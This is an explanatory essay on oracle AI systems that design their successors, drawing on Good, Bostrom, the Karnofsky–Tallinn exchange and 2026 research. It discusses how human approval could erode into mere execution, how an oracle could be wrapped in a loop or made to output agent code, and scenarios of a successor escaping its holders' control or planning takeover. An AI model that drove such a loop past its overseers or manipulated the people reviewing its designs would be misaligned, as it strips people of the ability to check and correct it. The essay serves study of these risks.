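# Oracle AI systems that design their successors: recursive self-improvement with humans in the loop

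## What it means for an oracle to design its successor

An oracle AI is a system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) used nearly this definition in *Thinking inside the box*, which examines how people might control such a system. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. An oracle cannot move money or start a machine. As *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out, it can change things only through the person who reads its answer.

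But that person can ask for a better AI. Suppose a company has an oracle that knows more about AI research than the company's own engineers do. The company asks it how to build a more capable system, builds that system, and then asks the new system the same question. The oracle only answers questions, yet after enough rounds the company may own something far more powerful than the original, or something that acts on its own. Researchers disagree about whether this is another form of runaway self-improvement or a slower and safer process because people build each system.

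The company here is the oracle's holder, meaning the person, firm or state that controls the oracle and decides what to ask and what to build. The new system is the oracle's successor. The cycle of asking, building and asking again is a human-mediated loop. It is one form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines recursive self-improvement in much the same way. It uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whether or not any one machine modifies itself.

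### Oracles, tools and agents

An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted agents with what he called tool AI in a 2012 post about the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI. Both use data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool only shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one.

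Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from oracles. The oracles in the discussions he had read were agents with goals of their own, trapped in a box, whereas a tool has no goals and so no reason to trick anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* nevertheless classified tool AI under "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The two usages are compatible if "oracle" describes only behaviour, because a tool in Karnofsky's sense behaves as an oracle does. An oracle in this sense may or may not have goals, and its user may be unable to tell from its answers alone.

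The leading AI systems of 2026 are agents, so their record bears on oracles only by analogy. But the difference between the two is small. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that a model invoked once is not an agent, while the same model running in a loop with tools and memory is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of the company's own research, describes what is probably the nearest thing to an oracle at work inside an AI company. Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into text editors. Later systems edited and ran the code themselves.

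### One turn of the loop

The company must first decide what would make the successor better. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. So the company's question to the oracle will include a measure of success, along with its limits on chips, money and time.

The oracle returns a design. The engineers read it, ask follow-up questions, perhaps request an alternative, and decide whether to go ahead. They may well try the idea on a small model first. If they go ahead, they write the code or paste it in, gather the data, reserve the compute (the processing power for training and experiments), start the training run and wait. When it ends, they test the successor to see whether it beats the old system and what else it does. If the results satisfy them, they ask the successor the original question. The generation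 time is the time one full round takes, and the gain per generation is the improvement it yields.

Each round would contain many smaller ones. Some of the oracle's ideas will fail, and because it cannot run experiments, a person has to test them and include the results in the next question. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which human researchers specify the initial system, the constraints and the evaluation protocol, and AI-driven processes both propose and test successor designs. An oracle can only propose them. Some safety measures would add to the human work. *Robust Computer Algebra* lists resetting an oracle after every question as a precaution, so that it cannot manipulate its user over a long series of answers. A company that did this would have to include the whole history of failed experiments in every question.

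### What a design contains

Genewein and colleagues' list of what AI might design for the next generation includes network architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network during training), search algorithms, chips, manufacturing processes and robot bodies. They also discuss gains from dividing work among specialized copies, and a design could specify that division too.

A system can also help build its successor in a less obvious way, by producing proofs, software tools and worked solutions that become training data. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own output while its underlying design stayed fixed. An oracle produces only answers, but a holder who trains the next model on those answers is using the oracle to build its successor without asking it for a design.

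A design cannot supply hardware, money, staff or the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so after a single prompt that gave no real detail on method, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a range of them. That system was an agent and ran the code itself, whereas an oracle would have given him instructions. The resulting model was still nowhere near as capable as the system that made it, which did not surprise him given the scale of model that an ordinary user's resources allow. But Conitzer also sees how the importance of scale could have the opposite effect, since a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a model larger and more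 powerful than itself.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning processing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it, has been growing about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms make the same hardware go 3 times further. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down. An oracle could contribute directly to the algorithmic gains. It could improve hardware only through designs that a factory then has to turn into chips, and spending depends on the holder's budget. These figures describe a decade in which people did most of the research, so they don't show how large the algorithmic factor might become with a strong oracle. Even so, Genewein and colleagues expect the wait for experiments and the manufacture of chips to hold back purely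 digital researchers, including those that run at superhuman speed.

### Author, judge or executor

The company's staff take part at every stage, but whether they are in charge depends on what they do. An engineer may be the author of the ideas. She has a theory about why the present system fails, uses the oracle to work out the details, and can spot a wrong answer because the plan is hers. She may instead be a judge, who works from the oracle's plan but understands it well enough to compare it with others and reject it. Or she may be an executor, who follows the plan because the last few worked. These roles are hard to tell apart from outside, because in each one a person reads a document and signs it, and the difference shows only when the document contains a mistake.

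Conitzer ran into this problem in October 2026 at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group was trying to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, but first had to settle what counted as recursive self-improvement. One question was whether the term applies when people still perform some steps while AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer remarks already seems true today. Another was whether it applies when the AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve the steps. In that case, people may at some point lose track of what is going on and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He recalls the 1997 film *Contact*, in which humanity takes the executor's role, building a device from alien plans without understanding the science behind it.

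Chen and colleagues sort research on self-improvement by who validates each change. In some work, a person reviews every change. In nearly all the papers they surveyed, an automatic signal scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. They call a system with no human review a closed loop. Executors review nothing, so a company staffed by them is very close to a closed loop, even though people still do the typing.

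The number of people involved doesn't reliably indicate how strong the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers. It defines "operational closure" as the fraction of the AI's potential contribution that survives development and reaches the successor. Closure can be high with many people at work, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's output efficiently, and low in a highly automated laboratory whose outputs keep failing evaluation.

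A person can also change roles within a round. The same engineer might be the author of the question, the judge of the training method and the executor of a chip layout that nobody on the staff can follow.

### A stronger oracle or an agent

The loop can have two quite different results. If the company keeps asking for a system that answers questions better, and gets one, the result is a stronger oracle. Karnofsky described something like this when he argued that self-improvement need not produce an agent. He imagined plugging a tool AI into a powerful improvement process that stops after a set number of iterations, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields a new tool.

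The company may also end up with an agent, possibly on purpose. *Robust Computer Algebra* lists as one attraction of an oracle that it could help researchers solve hard problems in designing independent agents, including safety problems. The technical step from oracle to agent can be small. According to Chen and colleagues, a model is turned into an agent by the "harness" around it, which consists of instructions, tool definitions, memory, and rules for when to stop. In Karnofsky's scheme the change is even smaller, since a programmer only replaces the instruction to display the best action with an instruction to execute it.

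If the successor is a stronger oracle, the next round of design still depends on people, although they must work with designs from a system that exceeds their abilities by more than the last one did. An agent with access to enough compute could run the next round itself. A company that only carries out the oracle's designs might not know which kind of system it was building until the successor was running.

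### Good's argument

The idea that machines designing machines could outpace their makers goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted on organism.earth), meaning a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

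In Good's argument, a machine designs other machines and need not rewrite itself. The idea of a machine that rewrites itself comes from later work, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces through Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system that improves its own capacity to improve, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Conitzer's definition, like Good's argument, has an AI system designing and creating "another, better AI system". Karnofsky had already objected, in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), that a fast takeoff need not involve a computer rewriting its own source code.

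An oracle can design another machine just by producing text. To rewrite itself, it would have to alter its own code, which is the kind of action an oracle does not take. The holder also keeps the old oracle, and can compare the successor with it or go back to it. A self-rewriting machine overwrites its earlier version unless someone has saved a copy.

The loop can also begin well before Good's threshold, because an oracle does not have to surpass every human at everything to suggest a better training method. Genewein and colleagues argue that weak loops involving people are already running in the automated search for network architectures and in AI-assisted chip design.

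Good's argument is weakest where it says that a machine "could" design a better one. Designing a better machine is not the same as building it, and an oracle relies on its holder's staff for every step between the design and a working successor. How much these people slow the loop is a separate question from how much they check it. An engineer might take a month to approve a plan she does not understand, or find a fatal flaw in an afternoon.

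## The view that this is an intelligence explosion by another route

If every improvement comes from the oracle, it may matter little that a person implements each design. The person slows each round somewhat, but each improvement still helps to produce the next. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, argued for something close to this view in 2011, when he and Karnofsky disagreed about whether the Singularity Institute's research was worth supporting.

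### The 2011 exchange

At a meeting in February 2011, the institute told GiveWell that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. GiveWell replied that a conversation with him might help change its mind, according to its published notes (GiveWell, 2011).

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails until 24 June. They released the emails with a paraphrased transcript of the call, which appears as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the call but not in the emails. He doubted the whole framework and thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

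The institute studied AI that rewrites its own source code, whereas Karnofsky expected something closer to what he later called tool AI. Tallinn first worried about how such a system would work out its answers, since a powerful one might turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce them. In the emails he turned to what people might do with an oracle that worked as intended.

Karnofsky had given him a concrete case. Suppose people work out how to convert data into predictions and program a computer to do it. Overnight, they have a far better predictor than any human, and no machine has rewritten itself. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered this. The next day, 13 May, he replied that such a "limited oracle" could exist in three forms:

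1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought that such a system was not really more powerful than its creators, and he would not call its arrival a takeoff.
2. The oracle can predict the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and it makes them. This is the classic picture of runaway self-improvement.
3. The oracle could come up with improvements to itself but refrains from making them.

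The discussion settled on the case of an oracle that could improve itself but does not. Tallinn at first assumed that protective mechanisms would have to keep it from doing so. Karnofsky thought none were needed, because he was imagining a program that calculates a prediction, prints it and stops. Tallinn accepted this, and on 15 May he reworded the case to cover an oracle that refrains "for whatever reason", including having no drive to improve itself.

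### The master program

Tallinn objected that such an oracle would not stay harmless for long. Someone would only have to connect it to a trivial "master" program, which would ask the oracle for improvements to its code, install them and ask again. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the two programs together would form the self-rewriting machine that Karnofsky had wanted to leave out of the discussion. A master program could also pursue some other goal. Tallinn imagined one that repeatedly asked which data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he later asked whether adding such a loop would be "rather trivial", Karnofsky answered that it probably would.

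In the human-mediated loop, a person does the master program's job. An engineer who asks for better code, installs it and asks again follows the same steps as the program. If she uses no judgement of her own, the main difference is that she is slower. Tallinn described something close to this in June. He wrote that an intelligence explosion might need only an AI that programs another AI, and that developers would probably use an early AI as a programmer because software teams are always looking for programming talent.

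He also thought that developers would have good reason to start the loop. In an email on 25 May, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether he agreed that improving the oracle's code would be "by far the lowest hanging fruit" for a developer who was not concerned with safety. Karnofsky thought probably not, since he would sooner ask such a system for superweapons or medical advances. Four weeks later, he was ready to bet that developers would ask a budding AI for ways to improve itself and then consider its suggestions. By then the two men agreed that people would ask, but they still disagreed about how carefully people would treat the answer.

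Tallinn compared the process to building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a new version of a compiler in the language it translates, then use the old version to translate the new one. He thought early versions of an AI would similarly be useful in its development. Karnofsky had said on the phone that teams of humans and computers tend to surpass human ability before computers do so alone. Tallinn attributed this to the differences between machines and people, which he thought made even an unfinished AI useful to a team.

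The comparison with compilers is good evidence that engineers see nothing strange in using a product to make its successor, but it gives little reason to think the gains would build on one another. People write the improvements to a compiler, and the old version only translates them. If nobody changes the source code, a compiler that repeatedly translates itself soon produces the same program every time.

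The comparison of the company's people to a trivial program also holds only for some improvements. A few lines of software can install code that the oracle's present computers can run at once, but they cannot pay for a training run or make a chip. The more an improvement requires physical resources, the more the loop depends on the company's people.

### The argument in four premises

Without the master program, the argument runs as follows.

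1. The oracle can design a better AI than people can.
2. The holder asks it for a design.
3. The holder builds what the oracle has designed.
4. The successor is better than the oracle at designing AI.

The oracle's holder now has a more capable successor to use in the same way, so the steps repeat. The argument requires only that the holder keep asking for designs and building them, and the AI doesn't have to want anything or act.

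The claim that an oracle could design better AI than people can is supported by *Thinking inside the box*, which finds "no strong reason to believe human level intelligence represents an upper limit" for machines. Tallinn gave more specific reasons to think human reasoning can be improved on. Evolution produced it recently, from unsuitable materials, and selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thought. A non-human mind would also be able to do things people can't, such as follow extremely long chains of inference. Karnofsky was less sure, because evolution had tested the human method over millions of years and a computer could not repeat the trial. But he was assuming that developers would create the oracle by working out how humans predict things and copying it. Developers did not make today's language models that way, so his doubt applies to them only loosely. The loop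 can also start before the oracle outdoes people on its own, if its suggestions already improve what they design together.

Developers' habits support the premise that an oracle's holder will ask it to design its successor, although copying code from a chatbot, as Anthropic's staff did, falls short of that. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that automating software development would have enormous practical advantages, and that the same ability would let an AI set off an intelligence explosion. A holder may therefore start the loop unintentionally by asking for help with ordinary programming and using the results in the next model.

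The argument depends mostly on the successor being better at designing AI. If the oracle is not yet good enough, the loop starts later, and a holder who declines to ask or to build can decide otherwise next year. But if the successor is no better at design than its predecessor, the loop stops even if everyone involved wants it to continue. A system could well improve at medicine, law and physics without improving at designing AI.

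Each successor can also be slightly better than the last without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of design ability, the second gains 5, the third 2.5, and so on. All four premises hold in every round, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each successor is instead 10 percent better than the last, ability grows almost elevenfold in 25 rounds. Only the second pattern looks like an explosion, and the four premises give no reason to expect it over the first.

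Tallinn's remarks about low-hanging fruit don't settle it either because, as Bostrom observes, the easiest improvements to AI often come first and the rest get harder, although some improvements make later ones easier.

Karnofsky and Tallinn spent little time on this. Karnofsky questioned whether an AI would be able to improve itself, but he called that "a more minor point" and conceded that it might be able to. At the end of the exchange, he concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed mainly about philosophy and social-science intuitions, such as how people would use a particular sort of AI. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a forum post, quotes this conclusion. The conclusion is fair, because they argued mostly about whether people would ask an AI to design its successor and then build it.

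### Bostrom on designs from an oracle

Tallinn took some of his vocabulary from Bostrom, whose book came out three years later. Bostrom distinguishes an oracle from a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and from a "sovereign", which has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. He argues that the three do not differ in what they ultimately make possible. An oracle could give its user step-by-step instructions for getting whatever a genie would have produced, or "it could even output the source code for a genie".

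Restricting the oracle's answers would not rule this out. In a note, Bostrom describes how a user could get a program from an oracle that answers only yes or no, by asking whether the program's first binary digit is a zero, then the second, and so on. At one question per second, a program of a million digits would take about eleven and a half days. Getting a large language model's parameters this way would take many thousands of years, but the code that trains such a model is far shorter.

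Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, says that the different types of AI "can be used to make one another". Grace then asks separately how likely they are to turn into one another. Bostrom's argument shows that someone with an oracle could use it to get an agent, but not how likely they are to do so. A cautious holder might never ask.

In discussing how fast AI might improve, Bostrom also writes that designing a successor "for present purposes, comes to the same thing" as an AI improving itself. He treats them as equivalent because he measures progress by adding up the skilled design effort that goes into a system from three sources: the system itself, the project developing it, and the rest of the world. The "crossover" comes when the system contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, any gain in its ability adds proportionally to the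 effort going into the next gain. In his simplest model, where the AI does all the work and improvement gets neither easier nor harder, its ability grows exponentially.

This measure counts only the intellectual work of design, so an engineer who follows the oracle's plan without understanding it contributes almost nothing, however many hours she works. A company could therefore pass the crossover while its staff still typed every command. This is the best theoretical support for the view that having humans carry out the oracle's plans changes little.

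But adding the three amounts assumes that human and machine effort can substitute for each other. If each round needs both a design from the oracle and tests that people choose, run and interpret, a thousand times more design effort would leave the company with many more untested designs. Bostrom's sum fits the loop best when the oracle's designs mostly work the first time, or when software can test them with little human help.

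Bostrom sees some value in the human intermediary. He compares an oracle, which could produce a blueprint for people to inspect and build, with a genie, which would control the equipment directly. He judges that the genie's extra speed and convenience would hardly be worth the loss of safety, since an oracle is easier to confine. He also suggests using an oracle to critique AI designs. If someone claims to have a safe design, the oracle's holder could ask it to identify any significant flaw and explain it in twenty words or fewer.

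Both supporters and critics of the loop can quote Bostrom. If he is right that the human intermediary adds little delay, then removing her would save little time, but keeping her would not slow the loop much either. The benefit of getting a blueprint from an oracle also depends on how well the user inspects it. If the user misses a flaw and builds the technology, Bostrom writes, the harm can follow "just as if the AI had implemented the solution itself".

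### Whether a human choice breaks the chain

An obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion, once started, continues without anyone's permission, whereas this loop needs permission every time. An engineer or her employer can decline to install an update, which the master program cannot do. On this account, the loop is a series of separate human decisions, like the yearly approval of a company's budget, and it makes no sense to call it an explosion.

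Tallinn's side can reply that a choice people nearly always make the same way delays the process rather than blocking it. The strength of this reply depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a company's board meets once a month to decide whether to build the latest design, and approves nine times out of ten. If a single refusal ended the programme, the chance of getting through ten generations would be about 35 percent, and the board would be a serious barrier. If the company can resubmit the design the following month with the same odds, ten generations take on average about a month longer than with no refusals. Even a board that refused half the time would add only about ten months.

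Real refusals are often of the second kind. A board that rejects a design because it failed a test or money was short will reconsider when the test passes or the money arrives, and it can still consult the oracle. A refusal lasts only while the reasons for it still apply and there are still people who will uphold it for those reasons. Tallinn also thought that competition between groups with oracles would push each group to reduce the time its system spent waiting for a human.

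The delay also depends on what the person has to do. Grace points out that human oversight might add little delay if people only had to check in with an AI once a day while it did an enormous number of tasks. If they had to fully understand every decision about how it used its internal resources, things "could get very slow".

Delay alone can matter a good deal. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A loop in which people approve each design and then wait for a training run could hardly be fast, but it could easily be moderate. Bostrom expects a moderate takeoff to give people some chance to respond with existing institutions and safeguards, but not enough time to develop new ones. "An intelligence explosion by another route" is therefore a fair name for the loop only if "explosion"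 can mean a process that takes months or years.

Another of Tallinn's arguments against Karnofsky can also be used against Tallinn's own side. Near the end of the emails, he listed what he took Karnofsky to believe: that the first highly capable AI would be an oracle, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make an AI of another kind. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10 percent chance because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 percent after weighing the other evidence. Karnofsky replied that any prediction can be rephrased to look like a long string of conditions. The four premises are also a string of conditions, and they have to hold in every round. But two of them depend on the holder's willingness, and a holder who refuses now can agree later, so multiplying the chances for each round would make the loop look less likely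 than it is.

A weakness in the reply about delay is that it treats refusals as random. A competent board would refuse more often when a design looked dangerous. If it approved nine designs and rejected the tenth because that one would have produced an agent beyond its control, it would still have approved nine in ten, but it would have stopped the chain at the only point where stopping mattered. Someone on the staff would have to recognize the dangerous design before anyone built it, and an engineer who follows the oracle's plans because the last nine worked would have approved the tenth too.

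## The view that people remain the authors and can stop the loop

Karnofsky expected the person between an AI and its successor to do more than Tallinn's master program would. She would read what the AI proposed, change the request if she disliked the answer, and stop once she had what she wanted. Each new system would still have human authors, who would use the AI as one of their tools. Karnofsky based this expectation on a specific idea of how the software would work, which he described in enough detail for others to look for flaws.

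### A program that reports and stops

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, he sketched the program on 18 May 2011 in a few lines of pseudocode. It has four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Go through the possible actions and predict, from a fixed set of data, what would happen if someone carried out each one.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the action with the highest score so far.
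4. When no actions are left, report the best one.

The user could then add a constraint and run the program again, as with a route on Google Maps. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step needed abilities that existing people and computers lacked. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn named the prediction step.

If people ask for a better AI, the program treats candidate designs as the possible actions, scores each by how capable the resulting system would be, and displays the winner. It doesn't install anything. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprinted part of Karnofsky's 2012 essay, read him the same way. On the commenter's reading, the tool might report that it would rewrite itself with certain code, but people would have to make the change.

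### Self-improvement with a stopping rule

In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky rejected two claims he had heard from many people. The first was that general AI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own code, and the second was that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He wrote that self-improving algorithms had so far caused few "explosions" in software. He also argued that someone with even a powerful self-improvement process could run it for a set number of rounds, or until it reached a set level of intelligence, and get a new tool at the end.

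In an earlier email to Tallinn, he had described another stopping rule, one he would use if he were greedy and owned such a system. He would have the program modify its prediction step and then work out how to take over the world. If the plan was fast and reliable enough, the program would display it and the loop would end. Otherwise, the program would modify the prediction step again.

These rules limit different things. A holder who fixes only the number of rounds doesn't know how strong the result will be unless she knows the gain per round in advance. Ten rounds that each add 10 percent leave a system about 2.6 times as capable as the original, while ten doublings leave it about a thousand times as capable. A threshold limits strength more directly, but she needs a test that measures it. She can apply the test only after a round has finished, so the last round may carry the system well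 past the limit. The greedy holder's rule relies on the program's confidence in its own plan, and that confidence comes from the step the program has just modified.

The process yields a tool as long as each round changes only how the program predicts and leaves the reporting step alone. In the human-mediated loop, the holder often receives a design for a whole new system, so she has to check that it also ends by reporting.

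Karnofsky's version of the loop could run through all its rounds with nobody watching, whereas the human-mediated loop stops after each round unless a person starts the next. But the person who sets a stopping rule can also ignore it, so someone who planned ten rounds can order ten more.

### Why a holder might leave the system as it is

Karnofsky also doubted that self-improvement would work well, or that a holder would want much of it. He contrasted general intelligence with chess to explain why an AI could not repeat the long trial and error behind human intelligence. A programmer who knows the rules of chess can simulate the game and let a program learn from its mistakes. To learn general intelligence the same way, a program would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire world, because without one it would have no clear way to tell a good change to its code from a bad one. Karnofsky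 could imagine an AI clever enough to cure every disease that still could not find a change it *knew* would improve its predictions in every domain. In June 2011 he gave substantial probability both to such an AI being able to improve its own algorithm and to its being unable to, at least efficiently.

He next argued that an AI capable of improving itself would already be useful enough without improvement. Someone who had just switched on such a system might feel confident of at least a week's lead over everyone else, and could use that week to develop superweapons directly, without the unnecessary risk of rewriting the system first. In his 2012 essay he argued more generally that the relevant self-improvement abilities would probably arrive with strong general AI or after it. The argument depends on that order, because if an AI can help build better AI before it can do the other things its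 holder wants, improving it is the obvious way to get them.

Finally, Karnofsky thought that even a greedy holder of such a system would be afraid to let it modify itself beyond recognition and then act in the world, particularly after reading the Singularity Institute's warnings. He himself would not have trusted a theory that promised to keep the system friendly, however thoroughly people had checked it.

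This is a good argument against letting go of the system all at once, but it is weaker against improvement in small steps. Karnofsky expected developers to take such steps, for example by building narrower programs that ran loops to improve parts of the process. A holder who compares each successor only with the one before it may find every change modest, yet after twenty rounds he could own a system that would have frightened him at the start.

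### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky accepted that people might be able to build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself, though he thought it unlikely. He argued that avoiding self-modification would remove only one part of the work of making such a system safe.

Yudkowsky objected that no program can go through all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A program needs a clever way of searching to solve a hard problem, such as the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Predicting what a move will do to a cube is trivial, so better prediction of that kind would not have helped. An oracle that outdid people on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

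If Yudkowsky is right, Karnofsky could not treat the ability to design better AI as optional, because an oracle that can answer very hard questions already invents new problem-solving programs, and designing a better AI takes much the same skill. But having the skill doesn't start the loop. An oracle that writes a program to answer one question and then discards the program is no more capable afterwards. Yudkowsky noted that people solved the cube without modifying themselves.

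Yudkowsky also questioned how much the person contributes. Karnofsky had argued that software naturally makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most software doesn't. Computers reallocate their memory without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People stay involved where their advice helps enough to justify asking for it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what a person adds by approving an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress on a precise answer.

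In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that developers have an AI work out a plan and print it in readable form. They would examine the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and then carry one out by other means. They would repeat this until they trusted the program, "at which point more automation may be called for". Yudkowsky doubted that they could read the plans well enough. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's competition for predicting film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms, and thought that people would struggle to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that the entry's developers had good tools for finding out.

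The end of Karnofsky's procedure is a problem for his own view, because it keeps people as judges only until the AI has earned their trust. His 2012 essay similarly suggested that, in data collection, developers could let an AI skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. If people applied the same policy to the human-mediated loop, they would gradually stop judging the AI's designs and only carry them out.

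### How the arguments have aged

AI now does much of the programming used to build new AI. More than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026 came from its model Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude works there as an agent rather than an oracle, so the comparison is loose. But Karnofsky's arguments were about what people would do with a capable AI, so they can be compared with what people have done.

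The argument that an AI able to improve itself would already be useful enough without further improvement has held up worst. AI became useful for building AI long before it could cure every disease or supply its owner with superweapons, so developers had good reason to use it to build its successors. However, Karnofsky had told Tallinn that programming was not the main difficulty. He thought the hard part would be improving the method of prediction itself, and the evidence on that point is more favourable to him.

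Karnofsky's argument from trial and error fits today's language models only loosely, but his question about how a program would recognize a good change is still central. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research ranks the signals that a system can learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and the system's own opinion of its work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with higher-ranked signals. Language models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback often fail, and sometimes make their answers worse. This is close to what Karnofsky predicted, although he required more than the loop needs. He asked for changes that improve prediction in every domain, but the system only has to get better at designing AI.

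Holders have been selectively cautious. Anthropic announced safeguards for its model Fable 5 that would quietly make it less helpful for an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers about the design of machine-learning chips, for reasons that included recursive self-improvement. Anthropic backed down after many others also complained. The company had tried to limit what its customers could get from the model while its own staff were using Claude to develop new models. Karnofsky, by contrast, imagined a holder who would be wary of improving his *own* system.

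A system's owners can lose track of it even if it hasn't modified itself beyond recognition. One employee quoted in an Anthropic report described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Ordinary research with better tools

In a more recent version of the view, AI may write the code and run the experiments, but people still decide what to aim for and what counts as success, so the work is ordinary research with better tools. This version does not depend on a particular software design.

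*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is a critique of that year's warnings about extinction. El Louadi argues that even when developers put a model into an evolutionary loop, people define the search space (the range of designs the process may consider), the fitness function that ranks those designs, and the mutation operators (the rules for turning one candidate into another). He adds that human teams conceived every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. He counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper.

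His claim about mutation operators was already doubtful when he made it. The 2025 system AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by having a language model propose changes. People choose the model and write its instructions, but they don't write the rules it uses to turn one program into another. The search space is also becoming less constrained. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps versions according to their scores on two programming tests, though parts of the search process stay fixed.

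The strongest part of El Louadi's case is that people still write the tests, but a system can improve greatly even when the test is fixed. People wrote the rules of chess and decided what counts as winning, and AlphaZero still learned to play better than any person. If a company tests how well a successor does AI research, people have defined the goal, and the loop can continue for as long as the scores go up. The company controls what the test measures, but not what else changes in the successor.

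El Louadi also offers evidence of diminishing returns. He calculates that between 2021 and 2025, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The fall in gains is weak evidence, because no model can score above 100 percent on MMLU and gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

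*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives his position better support. It examined 114 studies of self-improving systems to see how often researchers had shown that the improvement process got better, rather than the final product. The cleanest way to show this is a swap test, in which a researcher gives the old and new improvement procedures the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 met those conditions.

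A company with an oracle would face the same difficulty. Suppose the fourth system in a series designs a fifth that is much better. The fourth may be a better designer than the third was, or the gain may come from a larger budget or from what the engineers learned in the meantime. To find out, the company would have to give the third system the same starting point and resources and build its proposal as well, which few companies would pay for. So ordinary research with growing budgets could look like recursive self-improvement. But it could also be a mistake to dismiss a claim of recursive self-improvement because nobody has tested it properly, since the comparisons in those 23 studies usually favoured the new procedure.

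The most important reply to El Louadi is that he mostly argues against a narrower claim than the one at issue. He finds no sustained, open-ended and *autonomous* self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a more demanding possibility than recursive improvement in general, in which people may take part. People could define every goal and test in such a process, and it could still speed up.

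### Whether people supply the part that matters

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, accepts that AI has become much better at code and mathematics. He attributes much of this to a training method that rewards a model when software can confirm that its answer is correct. He argues that this doesn't mean models are improving at the other things they would need in order to improve themselves. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound is only noise. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, if something outside the loop has to generate the signal and change it when necessary.

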